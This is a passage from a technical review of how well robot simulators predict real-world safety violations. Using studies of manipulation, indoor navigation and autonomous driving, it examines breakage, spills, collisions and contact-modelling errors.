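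Including the monitor's verdicts did not improve the prediction of real safe success. Simulated success alone, which contains no safety information, had a correlation of 0.89 with real safe success, compared with 0.88 for simulated safe success.

On the real robot, 32 of the 134 successful rollouts (24%) were unsafe, compared with 3% in simulation. Nearly all of these unsafe successes were in the altered Clutter scenes, where π0.5 finished the task 27 times and broke the rule in 14 of those rollouts.

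Safe success also doesn't measure harm in failed attempts, because a failed rollout scores zero whether the robot stopped harmlessly or swept a glass off the table. Of the 123 real violations, 91 happened in failed rollouts. GR00T N1.6 had one safe success in 30 in both the original and altered Cabinet scenes, but 21 violations in the original and 4 in the altered one. Safe success is therefore close to worthless as a test of whether a simulator predicts harm, though it is a sensible headline figure for a developer who wants a robot that is both useful and safe. Reporting only the 0.88 would have been badly misleading, and Peng and colleagues deserve credit for publishing the 0.09 next to it.

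The counts also allow a first check of the argument that failure and harm share causes, so a simulator that predicts one should predict the other. Success and violations had a correlation of -0.73 in the simulated cells but only -0.25 in the real cells. Multiplying these by the 0.91 correlation between simulated and real success rates gives an expected correlation of about 0.17 between simulated and real violation rates, not far from the 0.09 observed. Shared causes may well exist, but on this robot the link between failure and harm was too weak for them to help much with prediction.

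### Scoring, grasping and scene matching

The simulator may not be the only cause of the 0.09, because the simulated and real rollouts were scored differently. A monitor scored the simulated ones, but it needs the exact position of every object at every step, which the researchers had only in simulation. On the real arm, the operator judged whether the robot had broken the rule.

A person and a monitor can easily count different events as violations. Someone told that the robot must drop nothing would probably count a cup that slips from the gripper onto the table, but the monitor would not. The monitor would count a glass that rocks to 50 degrees and settles back, though an operator who saw it end upright might let it pass. Violation rates from the two halves of a study are hard to compare unless both halves use the same thresholds.

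Strict scoring of drops by the human operator could explain a good part of the gap on Clutter, but it is less convincing for the rest. The operator recorded 4 violations in 90 rollouts of the original Clutter scene and 53 in 90 of the altered one, and strictness doesn't explain that increase. The real count was lower than the simulated one in three of the Cabinet cells, so human scoring was not consistently harsher.

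The researchers could find out without running the robot again. A person could score videos of the simulated rollouts the same way as the real ones, ideally without knowing what the monitor had decided. The researchers could also rescore the simulated data with a rule that counts a fall onto the table as a drop. Automatic scoring of real rollouts is harder but looks feasible, since *PACT* (2026), a method for training two-armed robots to avoid unsafe contact, used 3D perception software in its real-world tests to estimate the physical states that its safety constraints require.

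Another possibility is that the simulated gripper held objects more securely than real fingers would hold something like a smooth cup. ManiGuard runs on a simulator called OmniGibson. Stanford's *untucked_arm_pose_robot*, part of OmniGibson's documentation, lists three ways to model a grasp. "Physical" grasping relies on friction and finger force. "Assisted" grasping attaches an object to the gripper if it is between the fingers and touching them, and "sticky" grasping attaches any object that touches the fingers. Stanford's *Embodiments*, which covers an earlier simulator in the same family, explains that an assisted grasp is a rigid joint between hand and object that gives way only if the gripper opens, a large force acts on the joint or the two are pulled apart.

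Peng and colleagues matched the grasping assistance in each family to the setting they had used when collecting demonstrations, but the paper doesn't say which setting Clutter had. If it was an assisted one, simulated drops would be rare for a reason unrelated to the policy. But grasping assistance would not stop the arm from knocking over neighbouring cups, and that never happened in the simulated rollouts either. The monitor can detect toppling, since it applies the same 45-degree limit on Cabinet and found many violations there. Some other difference must also have contributed, perhaps in how the simulated tableware slides or how closely it was packed.

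Peng and colleagues describe their matching of the scenes as only approximate. They did not tune the simulated arm, camera view and textures to the real setup as carefully as Li and colleagues had for SIMPLER. Success rates still agreed at 0.91, but violation rates may be more sensitive to small mismatches. A gripper that is a centimetre off can still lift the target cup, but that centimetre may determine whether its finger hits the next one. The alterations could also differ, because recolouring an object in simulation leaves its mass and friction unchanged, while changing its appearance on a real table may mean using a different cup or adding a layer of tape.

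Using a single physical scene per task makes this worse. If one glass stood slightly too close to the target, it stood there in all 30 rollouts of the original scene, and more repeats would only have measured the wrong arrangement more precisely. The reliability of 0.93 accounts for chance variation within a fixed setup, but not for this kind of error. Contact is sensitive to very small differences even inside the simulator. Peng and colleagues ran one scenario twice with the same starting state and seed, and rendering noise alone changed 39% of the pixels in the first overview image. Both rollouts succeeded but took different lengths of time. Ten physical arrangements with three rollouts each would have been more informative than one arrangement with thirty.

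The experiment doesn't show whether simulators in general predict violations poorly or whether this one did because it only roughly matched this table. It does show that a simulator can match a scene well enough to predict success but not nearly well enough to predict violations. Most people who simulate robots will have a match about this good or worse.

### A third of the real rollouts broke a rule

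The real robot violated a safety rule in 123 of 360 rollouts, or 34%. These were mostly mishaps with household objects on a table, and a toppled roll of paper towels counted as much as a broken glass would have. The experiment was informative only because violations were this common. With a true violation rate of 1%, the same 360 rollouts would have produced three or four violations, most of the twelve cells would have had none, and the correlation would have been meaningless. The study therefore does not test whether simulators can predict rare harms on real robots.

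The Clutter results do give one warning about rare failures. Simulation produced no violations, but the violation rate was 32% in the one Clutter scene that Peng and colleagues built on a real table. Zero violations in 180 simulated rollouts would normally imply a rate below about 1.7%, with 95% confidence. The main simulated evaluation suggested an even lower rate. Seven policies, counting the versions before and after fine-tuning separately, attempted Clutter tasks 5,775 times. They touched a relevant object in 4,013 of those rollouts and never broke the rule, which would put the rate among those 4,013 below one in a thousand.

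## Breakage, spills and impacts: what a simulator must get right about contact

ManiGuard's Clutter task had 57 real violations and no simulated ones, a gap that may partly come from how the simulator handles contact. Whether a touch does harm depends on details of contact that a success condition rarely tests. A glass cracks because of the peak force on it, which may last only a few milliseconds. A plate slips when its load exceeds what friction can carry, and a spill depends on how the liquid moves as the cup tilts and stops. Ordinary robot simulators do not compute fracture, so a simulated mug stays whole when it hits the floor.

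### How a simulator computes contact

Most robot simulators treat objects as rigid and calculate contact from a few physical laws. The survey *Contact Models in Robotics* (2023) describes these laws. Under the Signorini condition, objects cannot overlap, contact can push but not pull, and there is no contact force between objects that are apart. Coulomb's law limits friction to the pressing force multiplied by a friction coefficient, μ. An object slides when holding it still would take more friction than this limit allows.

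Solving these laws exactly for every contact at every time step is slow, so simulators approximate them. Drake lets objects overlap slightly and pushes them apart with a stiff, damped spring. MuJoCo also softens contact, by solving an easier optimisation problem that always has a single solution. Bullet keeps objects rigid but solves contacts one at a time, and may stop before the forces are fully consistent. PhysX pushes overlapping objects apart within a single time step. Some simulators omit contact forces where the task doesn't need them, as the navigation simulator Habitat did when it let robots slide along walls.

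Approximating contact can create motion that would not happen in reality. *A Tutorial on Complementarity-Based Contact Models for Robotics* (Beker, 2026) shows that the kind of simplification MuJoCo uses can cause creep, where an object that should stay still slowly slides, and lift-off, where a sliding object rises from the surface. Neither matters much when a robot moves a can across a table, but creep matters more if the robot has to hold a full glass for a minute.

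Softened contact also changes the peak force. If a 0.37 kg object lands at 2 m/s and stops without bouncing, the impact removes 0.74 newton-seconds of momentum, however long it takes. Over 2 milliseconds, the average force is 370 newtons, but over 20 milliseconds it is only 37. The object ends up in the same place in both cases, yet the harder impact might break it.

### How a 10% friction error multiplies drops

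Consider a gripper lifting a mug between two fingers. If each finger presses with force N, friction can carry at most 2μN. The mug needs an upward force of m(g + a), where m is its mass, g is gravity and a is the arm's upward acceleration. The grasp therefore holds as long as

μ ≥ m(g + a) / 2N.

A 0.6 kg mug gripped with 10 newtons per finger needs a friction coefficient of 0.29 when it hangs still and 0.35 when the arm accelerates upward at 2 m/s². The required coefficient therefore varies from lift to lift. For illustration, assume it follows a bell curve with a mean of 0.30 and a standard deviation of 0.05, and that the simulator's friction coefficient is 10% too high.

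| Real / simulated friction | Real drops | Simulated drops | Lifts that end differently | Real drops per simulated drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35 / 0.385 | 15.9% | 4.5% | 11.4% | 3.6 |
| 0.40 / 0.440 | 2.3% | 0.26% | 2.0% | 8.9 |
| 0.45 / 0.495 | 0.13% | 0.005% | 0.13% | 28 |

In the middle row, 98% of lifts end the same way in simulation and reality. The success rates are 99.7% in simulation and 97.7% in reality, which a validation study would consider excellent agreement, but the simulator misses about eight in nine drops. If its friction were 10% too low instead, it would show about five times as many drops as really occur.

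The multiplier grows as drops become rarer, because a bell curve falls off ever more steeply towards its tail. A correction factor measured on a slippery object would therefore be far too small for an object that seldom slips. The exact factors assume a bell curve, and a distribution with a fatter tail would give smaller ones.

### Tests against real impacts

Friction settings can be wrong by much more than 10%. In *Validating Robotics Simulators on Real-World Impacts*, Acosta, Yang and Posa (2021) compared Drake, MuJoCo and Bullet with recordings of 550 tosses of a 10 cm acrylic cube onto a wooden table. They searched for the friction, stiffness and damping that made each simulator match the cube's real motion most closely. A tilt test had given a friction coefficient of 0.18 for the cube.

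| Simulator | Best-fitting friction | Mean position error, % of cube width | Mean rotation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drake | 0.10 | 13.5% | 16.5° |
| Bullet | 0.36 | 14.9% | 16.5° |
| MuJoCo | 0.22 | 25.1% | 21.7° |

An average error of one or two centimetres is good for a tumbling cube, though the researchers tuned and scored the simulators on the same tosses. The friction values are more worrying. By Coulomb's law, the real cube should start to slide on a board tilted by about 10 degrees, but with the settings that best reproduce the tosses, it would slide at 6 degrees in Drake and 20 in Bullet. The fitted coefficient evidently compensates for other errors in the impact model, so it may be wrong for other events, such as a cube slipping out of a gripper. In *Fundamental Limitations in Performance and Interpretability of Common Planar Rigid-Body Contact Models*, Fazeli, Zapolsky and colleagues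 (2017) also found that when they fitted six impact models to recorded collisions, the best parameters were hard to interpret physically.

The simulators reproduced some tosses much less accurately than the average. The simulated cube usually bounced too little, and occasionally it slid where the real one bounced, then came to rest on a different face from the real one. All three simulators reproduced several tosses poorly, often when an edge or corner struck the table, but the researchers found no property that reliably set these tosses apart. A safety test would need to get such cases right, because a jar that bounces differently may roll off the counter.

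Acosta and colleagues also simulated 22 landings of Cassie, a two-legged robot, in Drake and MuJoCo. Both simulators closely matched the speed of the robot's descending body over the 50 milliseconds around impact. The researchers concluded that simulators can be suitable for designing controllers that involve impacts, and that contact settings don't need extensive tuning because a wide range of them gives accurate motion. But if many stiffness values produce nearly the same motion, matching the motion can't show which one produces the right force, which is needed to predict breakage. MuJoCo's impacts lasted longer and had lower peak forces than those in the other two simulators, so the choice of simulator alone could determine whether a virtual glass breaks.

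Newer simulators have similar trouble with impacts. In *GAUGE* (2026), Wang, Feng and colleagues recorded real objects with motion-capture cameras and rebuilt the scenes in Isaac Sim, Genesis and Newton. They used measured physical properties and left the other settings at their defaults. A value of 1 in the table means that the simulated path differed from the average real path by as much as a typical real trial did.

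| Test | Isaac Sim | Genesis | Newton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal cube sliding down a slope | 0.61 | 0.58 | 1.95 |
| Metal cube sliding on a turntable | 0.17 | 0.57 | 20.04 |
| Plastic corner-shaped block falling onto a slope | 1.26 | 1.60 | 1.75 |
| Plastic wedges and pyramids falling | 1.53 | 10.04 | 6.05 |
| Rubber ball bouncing | 15.63 | 22.50 | 22.71 |

The best simulators matched real sliding to within the variation between real trials, but none came close to reproducing the bouncing ball. The simulators also failed on Newton's cradle, the row of hanging metal balls in which an impact at one end drives out the ball at the other. The outgoing ball carried 93% of the momentum in reality, but only a fifth to a quarter of that in Isaac Sim and Newton, and Genesis produced no valid run. Tuning might improve these results, but many people use the default settings, and household accidents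 often involve one object knocking into another.

### Forces and spills on real robots

Few studies compare simulated contact forces with measured ones. *Proprioceptive Finger Force Estimation for Reliable Box Manipulation* (2026) did so by sending the same three-tap command to a robot finger in MuJoCo and on hardware. The force traces differed by 5.3 newtons (root mean square), even with matched starting positions and controller settings. The test used one finger and one sequence of taps, so it shows only that a gap of this size can occur.

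A simulator can predict the right outcome even when it gets the contact force wrong. In *GS-Playground* (2026), a simulated gripper held on to its object under every simulator setting tested, but the supporting force oscillated strongly with one of MuJoCo's calculation methods. All of these runs would pass a success check, but the oscillating force might break a rule against excessive force.

In *Genie Sim Benchmark*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) found a correlation of 0.97 between simulated and real task scores across 22 combinations of robot and task, but they had no real contact forces to compare with the simulated ones. When they replayed a recorded grasp of a sponge in PhysX, contact settings fitted in MuJoCo raised the position error from 26 to 525 millimetres, and the simulated robot no longer lifted the sponge. New contact settings made for PhysX fixed this. Measurements used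 to tune one simulator therefore do not automatically make another accurate.

There is little direct evidence on how well simulators predict liquid spills. *Vision-based robot manipulation of transparent liquid containers in a laboratory setting* (2024) compared simulated and real spills for 50 pours from a cell-culture flask. The simulator overpredicted the spill in 35 pours, by 2.1 mL on average and 13.2 mL at most, and underpredicted it in the other 15, by 0.5 mL on average and 2.4 mL at most. Across all 50 pours, it overpredicted by about 1.3 mL on average, while the average real spill was less than 1 mL. Overpredicting spills is a cautious error for laboratory work, and simulated and real spills agreed better when little liquid spilled. But a simulator can underpredict spills of a different liquid. In *To Stir or Not to Stir* (2019), a robot that had planned its pours in an approximate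 simulator spilled far more glycerin than expected, because glycerin stuck to the container.

### Drops that happen only in simulation

Contact errors can also create harms that no real robot would cause. *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) investigates why objects sometimes shot out of containers in RoboTwin 2.0, a benchmark that runs on PhysX. In one rollout, the policy LingBot-VA placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can's speed then jumped from 0.2 to 22 m/s with no part of the robot touching it.

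The researchers traced these ejections to a fixed threshold in PhysX's collision detection. The basket's thin walls contain triangles so small that PhysX treats them as having no area and then reports an overlap where there is none. The median false overlap between can and basket was 21.5 millimetres. PhysX removes an overlap within one time step, here 4 milliseconds, and moving 21.5 millimetres in that time requires a speed of 5.4 m/s.

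On five tasks that involved placing or stacking objects in containers, 40 of LingBot-VA's 44 failures included such an ejection. After the researchers lowered the threshold, the policy succeeded in 98 of 100 new rollouts, up from 89, with no ejections. These figures measure task success, but a safety monitor would presumably have recorded many of the ejected objects as drops and attributed them to the policy.

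Across all 50 RoboTwin tasks, 80 of 2,060 rollouts (3.9%) contained an event that the detector flagged. If a quarter of these counted as drops, they would add about one percentage point to the simulated violation rate, enough to double a true rate of 1%. Two benchmarks that run on MuJoCo had fewer and slower events, in 7 of 700 rollouts (1%), but that is still ten times the rate of a harm that happens once in a thousand attempts.

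### How OopsieVerse turns contact into damage

Objects in ordinary simulators don't break, so researchers who want to count breakages have to add a rule for them. *OOPSIEVERSE* (Balaji, Bahety and colleagues, 2026) does this with a plugin for two simulators, OmniGibson and the MuJoCo-based RoboCasa. Every rigid part of an object or the robot starts with 100 health points. The plugin subtracts any damage at each time step, and an object's health is that of its most damaged part.

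For mechanical damage, the plugin splits each contact force into the component along the part's acceleration, F∥, and the component at right angles to it, F⊥. The first mostly reflects impacts and the second squeezing or steady pressure. It adds up each component over all contacts and computes

damage per step = Λ × max(αF∥ + βF⊥ − threshold, 0).

The weights α and β set how sensitive an object is to each kind of force, and Λ sets how quickly it loses health above the threshold. Balaji and colleagues chose these values by hand.

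| Object | α | β | Threshold | Λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wine glass | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Beer bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 15 | 100 |
| Wine bottle | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 100 |
| Plate | 1.0 | 0.5 | 50 | 10 |
| Box of crackers | 0.1 | 0.8 | 200 | 1 |

An impact of 15 newtons leaves the wine glass at full health, but one of 16 newtons destroys it in a single step. A force error of 5.3 newtons, like the one in the finger-tapping test, would be more than enough to change the result. Some values also look arbitrary. The beer bottle, for example, is as fragile as the wine glass. The researchers say they wanted a usable proxy for unsafe contact rather than an exact model of each material, and users can edit the values.

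Heat and liquid damage, which the plugin computes only in OmniGibson, follow the same pattern. A laptop loses 0.1 points per step for each degree above 50. It takes no damage from contact with up to 20 simulated liquid particles, but loses five points per step for each additional one. None of the three formulas includes the length of a time step, so halving the step would double the damage from the same steady overload.

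Tests with the plugin showed a large gap between how often a task was completed and how often it was completed safely. GR00T opened a microwave door in 92% of simulated rollouts but did so without damage in only 4%. How well these results predict damage in a real kitchen depends on how accurate the simulated forces and hand-set thresholds are.

### Safety training that survived on hardware

Balaji and colleagues then tested whether training with simulated damage made a real robot safer. They used two tasks: putting a cereal box on a shelf that held fragile objects, and pouring water near a laptop. The baseline policies learned from simulated demonstrations by people who saw no damage readings. For the damage-aware policies, the researchers started with a larger pool, which included demonstrations by people who saw the readings, and removed every demonstration in which an object's health fell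 below 95. Each method had 10 real trials per task.

| Training | Completed | Completed safely | Unsafe behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without damage information | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| Filtered by simulated damage | 15 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |

Unsafe behaviour fell from 75% to 15%, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0003, Fisher's exact test). The robot also completed about as many tasks as before, so it did not become safer by doing nothing. This is good evidence that a large safety improvement made in simulation can carry over to hardware, which is more useful to a developer than a correlation.

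It is much weaker evidence that the damage calculations are accurate. The real robot had no health readings, so the researchers judged safety by eye, counting events such as a toppled bottle or water on the laptop. An impact that weakened a glass without knocking it over would have looked safe. The hardware results might well be the same even if the wine-glass threshold were wrong by a factor of three.

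Rough thresholds may have been good enough because of how the policies became safer. In simulation, the damage-aware shelving policy tended to put the cereal box near a paper bag, away from the fragile objects. Avoiding glass requires knowing where it is, but not how much force would break it. The force calculations would matter more for a robot unloading a dishwasher, because it has to touch the glasses.

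The test also compared only two training methods, whose rates of unsafe behaviour were 60 percentage points apart, so it doesn't show whether simulation could rank policies that are closer together. It doesn't test frequency transfer either, because the simulated and real results for these tasks came from different policies. The simulated policies used processed camera images, while the policies on the real arm received the objects' positions directly.

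Forty real trials were enough to compare the two methods because unsafe behaviour was common, occurring in 18 of them. If the methods had caused harm in 1% and 0.2% of attempts, a fivefold difference like the one observed, 20 trials of each would have had a 79% chance of producing no harm at all.

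## Indoor navigation: a collision rule that made success rates misleading

In indoor navigation, harm is easier to define than breakage, because the robot either hits something or it doesn't. But Habitat, a widely used simulator, handled collisions so badly that its predictions of task success were unreliable. Kadian and colleagues found the fault in their 2020 study, which introduced the correlation between simulated and real scores as a test of navigation simulators. *The Reality Gap in Robotics*, a 2025 review, still lists that correlation among the main evaluation metrics.

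### The same room in reality and in Habitat

Kadian and colleagues used a LoCoBot, a small wheeled robot, in a 6.5 by 10 metre laboratory room. They arranged tall cardboard boxes in easy, medium and hard layouts, scanned each layout with a 3D camera in about ten minutes, and loaded the scans into the Habitat simulator. They also wrote software that let them switch the same navigation code between the real and simulated robots by changing one line.

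The nine policies combined three kinds of input (colour images, depth readings, and depth estimated from colour images) with three training settings. Every policy attempted five routes in each layout three times, which made 405 real runs and 405 simulated ones. The real runs took about six minutes each, or 40.5 hours in all.

At each step, the robot could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 30 degrees or stop. A run succeeded if the robot stopped within 20 centimetres of its goal in at most 200 steps. The researchers also computed a path-weighted score, which is zero for a failed run and, for a successful run, the length of the shortest possible path divided by the length of the path taken.

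### How sliding inflated the scores

In Habitat, a simulated robot that drove into a wall slid along it instead of stopping. Many video games do the same because it makes a character easier for a person to steer. If a robot meets a wall at 30 degrees and keeps only the part of its motion parallel to the wall, a 25-centimetre step still moves it about 22 centimetres.

Policies trained by trial and error learned to exploit the collision rule. A policy could steer into the corner of an obstacle and slide around it to the other side. Habitat then measured the step as a straight line between its start and end points, even where that line ran through the obstacle, so the collision counted as a shortcut and raised the path-weighted score. The real LoCoBot had bump sensors that stopped it on contact, so the same commands left it stuck against the obstacle.

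With sliding on, eight of the nine policies succeeded in nearly every simulated run, although their real success rates varied widely. Kadian and colleagues then tested eleven levels of random error in the robot's movements, each with sliding on and off, and kept the combination with the highest correlation.

| Measure | Sliding on | Sliding off |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation for success | 0.18 | 0.844 |
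| Correlation for path-weighted score | 0.603 | 0.875 |
| Pairs of policies in the wrong order by path-weighted score | 9 of 36 | 5 of 36 |
| MMRV for path-weighted score | 0.11 | 0.04 |

The last row is a new calculation from the published scores. Both columns have movement error set to zero, as in the original simulator, so the change in sliding accounts for the whole improvement. With only nine policies, the correlations are imprecise (the 95% intervals are roughly -0.55 to 0.75 for 0.18 and 0.41 to 0.97 for 0.844), but the mechanism is clear enough that chance is not a good explanation.

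The three policies trained with sliding benefited most from it in simulation. When the researchers turned sliding off in a separate set of simulated houses, these policies lost 44% of their path-weighted score, while the other six lost just over a quarter. Kadian and colleagues write that policies which exploit sliding "fail disastrously in the real world", but in their own laboratory tests the three policies trained with sliding averaged 0.61 on the real robot, slightly above the 0.55 of the other six. Sliding clearly made the simulator's scores a poor guide to real performance, but it is less clear that it made the policies worse.

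A simulator can also be too strict about contact. *GASE* (2026), which reconstructs real scenes for robot training, reports that a navigation policy succeeded less often in simulation than on the real robot and attributes this to stricter simulated collisions.

### What tuning on success cannot show

Kadian and colleagues did not compare collisions in simulation with collisions in reality. Under their limit of 40 collisions per run, a run with 39 that reached the goal counted as a full success. Their results would therefore be consistent with a policy that bumps boxes twelve times per run in reality and twice in simulation, as long as it reached the goal in both.

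The wrong collision model distorted even the ranking by success, so people who care only about success also have a reason to model collisions properly. But a better success ranking doesn't show that a simulator predicts collisions accurately. Turning sliding off made the simulated robot stop on contact like the real one and improved the ranking, yet the study didn't show that the two robots hit things equally often, in the same places or equally hard.

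Another risk of tuning a simulator to maximise a success correlation is that the search can choose a physically wrong setting because it improves the score. The correlation was highest with movement error set to zero, although no real robot moves exactly as commanded. Kadian and colleagues suggest that their error model, borrowed from earlier measurements of the robot, may not have matched conditions in the room. That is probably right, but a simulated robot that never drifts off course will also avoid some boxes that a drifting one would hit, so zero could be among the worst settings for predicting collisions.

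Researchers can also mistake a tuned setting for a fact about robots. In *Navigating to Objects in the Real World*, Gervet, Chintala and colleagues (2022) said they left movement error out of training because Kadian and colleagues had found that it hurt real-world performance. But Kadian and colleagues' search had varied the error only in the simulator used for testing. Among the policies they trained with movement error, those trained with more of it did better on the real robot for all three kinds of input.

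The final correlation was also measured on the same nine policies used to choose among the 22 settings. A fairer test would tune the settings on some policies and report the correlation on others. For safety, the tuning should also include collision counts. This would have added little work, since enforcing the limit of 40 collisions on the real robot already required counting them.

### A contest in which any collision is a failure

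The Benchmark Autonomous Robot Navigation (BARN) Challenge has a stricter rule on contact, counting a trial only if the robot reaches the goal without a collision. *Autonomous Ground Navigation in Highly Constrained Spaces* (Xiao, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes the first contest, and their yearly reports from 2023 to 2026 have the same main title. Each team writes software for a Jackal, a wheeled robot with a laser scanner. It first runs 500 times in simulation, ten times in each of 50 obstacle fields the teams have not seen. The best teams then drive a real Jackal through three courses of cardboard boxes, with a few centimetres of clearance around the robot.

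| Year | Real successes out of 9, from best to worst simulated score | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2, 8, 4 | 1 of 3 |
| 2023 | 9, 6, 5, 3, 0, 4 | 13 of 15 |
| 2024 | 6, 5, 0, 5 | 4 of 6 |
| 2025 | 3, 1, 7, 1 | 3 of 6 |
| 2026 | 7, 5, 0, 3 | 5 of 6 |

Over the five years, the simulated scores ranked 26 of 36 pairs of finalists correctly and 8 incorrectly, with 2 ties. That is better than guessing, but not good enough to pick a winner with confidence. The finalist with the best simulated score in 2022 came last on the real courses, and the 2025 winner had ranked seventh in simulation.

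Even this moderate agreement overstates how well the simulator predicts real performance, because most teams had adjusted their software on site. In 2022, the organisers had planned to run the submitted systems unchanged, but none could finish a real trial without a collision, so each team got 30 minutes per course for tuning. The fifth-place team in 2023, which had no successes, could not attend, and the organisers ran its software as submitted. The scoring is also generous, since only the best three of five timed trials on each course count.

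Since 2025, the organisers have also run "cold trials", in which a team gets no chance to tune its software to the course. These allow a rough comparison of simulated and real failure rates. In 2026, a completed simulated trial earned at most 0.5 points and a failed one earned nothing, so the winner's average of 0.4975 means it failed at most 0.5% of its simulated trials. By the same reasoning, the four finalists together failed at most about 4% of their simulated trials, but they failed 11 of their 12 real cold trials.

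Much of that difference must come from the courses, which the organisers had made harder than in earlier years. The simulated fields ranged from nearly open to very tight, while every real course was tight. The contest shows that a robot that almost always succeeds in simulation can fail almost every time in a real setting of the same general kind. Because the courses differed, it doesn't show how wrong the simulator would be about a matched course.

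The reports also combine collisions with failures to reach the goal, both in simulation and on the real courses, so the published results don't show whether the simulator ranked the teams correctly by collisions alone.

The definition of a collision has changed too. In 2025, the organisers decided that a real collision counted only if it moved a box, so the robot could graze one without penalty. That year's winner completed all five trials on the first course without tuning, but touched boxes in two of them. The other three teams had no successes in 15 attempts. *EA-Nav* (2026) counts a frontal collision with a fixed box as a failure but allows contact with a movable barrier. Each rule is sensible for its purpose, but they would give different collision rates for the same runs.

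### Real collisions in six homes

Gervet and colleagues published a collision count for every real run. They sent a Stretch, a light wheeled robot with an arm, to find objects such as a couch or a toilet in six unfamiliar homes. They compared three systems over 60 episodes each. The classical system builds a map and heads for the nearest unexplored area. The modular system builds the same map but uses a trained network to choose where to look. The end-to-end system uses a single network to turn images and position readings directly into movements.

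| System | Success, simulated / real | Real collisions per episode | Real episodes without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modular | 81% / 90% | 4.7 | 6 of 60 |
| Classical | 78% / 80% | 5.6 | 4 of 60 |
| End-to-end | 48% / 23% | 14.6 | 0 of 60 |

The collision columns are new calculations from the published counts. The end-to-end system's longer episodes explain part of the difference in collisions, but it still had about 11 collisions per 100 steps, compared with 5 for the modular system. A laser scanner detected the collisions, so some may have been very close approaches without contact.

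The end-to-end system had the lowest simulated success rate of the three, but simulated success was a misleading guide to how its four versions compared. The version in the table had the lowest simulated success rate of the four but did best in a trial in one real home, while the version with the highest rate, 77%, never succeeded there. The paper doesn't report simulated collision counts, so it is unknown whether they would have predicted the real ones. Real-world success rates were a poor measure of contact, since the modular system hit something in 48 of its 54 successful episodes.

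Gervet and colleagues also found that the modular system failed for almost entirely different reasons in simulation and in real homes. In simulation, more than half of the failures came from misidentified objects, often because the scanned homes looked distorted. Most of the rest came from flaws in the scanned geometry that left the robot stuck in narrow passages. In the real homes, five of the six failures came from the depth camera. Sometimes noise made an open door look blocked, and sometimes the camera's readings showed open space where there was a mirror or television. The simulator used perfect depth readings, so it could not produce these failures.

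The researchers scanned one of the homes and repeated its ten episodes in simulation. The modular system's totals were close, with eight successes in simulation and nine in the real home. The paper reports a Pearson correlation of 0.70 between the outcomes of individual episodes, but this figure is probably the share of episodes that had the same outcome in simulation and reality. Two versions of the end-to-end system never succeeded in the real home, so their correlations are undefined, yet the paper lists values of 0.20 and 0.30, which equal their shares of matching outcomes. If the 0.70 is also such a share, the modular system's one real failure was in an episode it had completed in simulation, and it succeeded in the real home in both episodes it had failed in simulation. The correlation would then be -0.17, and the simulator's recall, the share of real failures that it also showed as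 failures, would be zero. One real failure is far too few to estimate recall, but this reading fits the researchers' statement that each system failed different episodes in simulation and reality.

Collisions were so common in these homes that 60 episodes were enough to compare the three systems. Severe cases were rarer. The modular system had 25 collisions in one episode, 30 in another, and no more than 14 in any other. Its two worst episodes both failed because of reflections in a television. The classical system's worst episode, with 37 collisions, involved a mirror.

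Two such episodes in 60 suggest a real-world rate of about 3%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 12%. More simulated episodes would not have helped estimate this rate, because a television never looks like an open doorway in a simulator with perfect depth readings.

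## Re-running simulated failures on a real car and a real rover

The navigation studies mostly compared averages. Some researchers have instead searched a simulator for scenes in which a vehicle fails, then rebuilt those scenes physically to see whether it fails again. This checks the simulator scene by scene and limits the expensive real trials to scenes where the vehicle is likely to fail.

*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, uses "false alarm" for a simulated failure that does not happen in reality and "false confidence" for a real failure that does not appear in simulation. False confidence is more dangerous, and researchers who repeat only the simulated failures will miss it. The two main experiments that re-ran simulated failures on real vehicles, one with a car and one with a rover, therefore also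 repeated scenes that had gone well in simulation.

### A hesitating pedestrian on a test track

In *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, Fremont, Kim and colleagues (2020) tested a Lincoln sedan running Apollo, an open-source self-driving program, at a test track in California. They scanned part of the track with lidar and cameras and built a digital copy of it in a driving simulator. In their test scene, the car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian starts to cross, stops partway and then walks on. Cases differ only in how long the pedestrian waits before setting off, how far they walk before hesitating, and how long they hesitate.

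A run was unsafe if the centre of the car ever came within 2.5 metres of the pedestrian. The researchers simulated 1,294 random cases, of which about 2% were unsafe, and chose seven to repeat on the track. Of these, F1 and F2 had been unsafe in simulation. M1, M2 and M3 had been safe, but cases with similar timings had been unsafe. S1 and S2 had been safe and had only safe cases around them. On the track, a motorised platform pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road.

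| Case | Closest distance in simulation | Closest distance in each real run | Unsafe real runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| F2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| M1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| M2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
| M3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| S1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
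| S2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Of the eight track runs of cases that failed in simulation, five were unsafe (62.5%, exact 95% interval 24% to 91%), and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 track runs of cases that were safe in simulation, 14 were safe (93.3%, exact 95% interval 68% to 99.8%). Both intervals assume that repeated runs of the same case are independent. The samples are small, but the difference between the two groups is unlikely to be luck (p = 0.009, Fisher's exact test), so the simulated results helped predict the real ones, at least for this intersection.

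The exception was M3. Its closest distance in simulation was 5.85 metres, and two of the three real runs had similar distances, but in the other the car passed within 1.94 metres of the dummy. The simulated distance gave no sign of this danger and was even larger than that of S1, which the researchers had picked as robustly safe. The failures of cases with similar timings in simulation were a better warning. One near miss can't establish a rule, but it suggests that testers should check what happens when they change a scene slightly, as well as the margin in a single simulated run.

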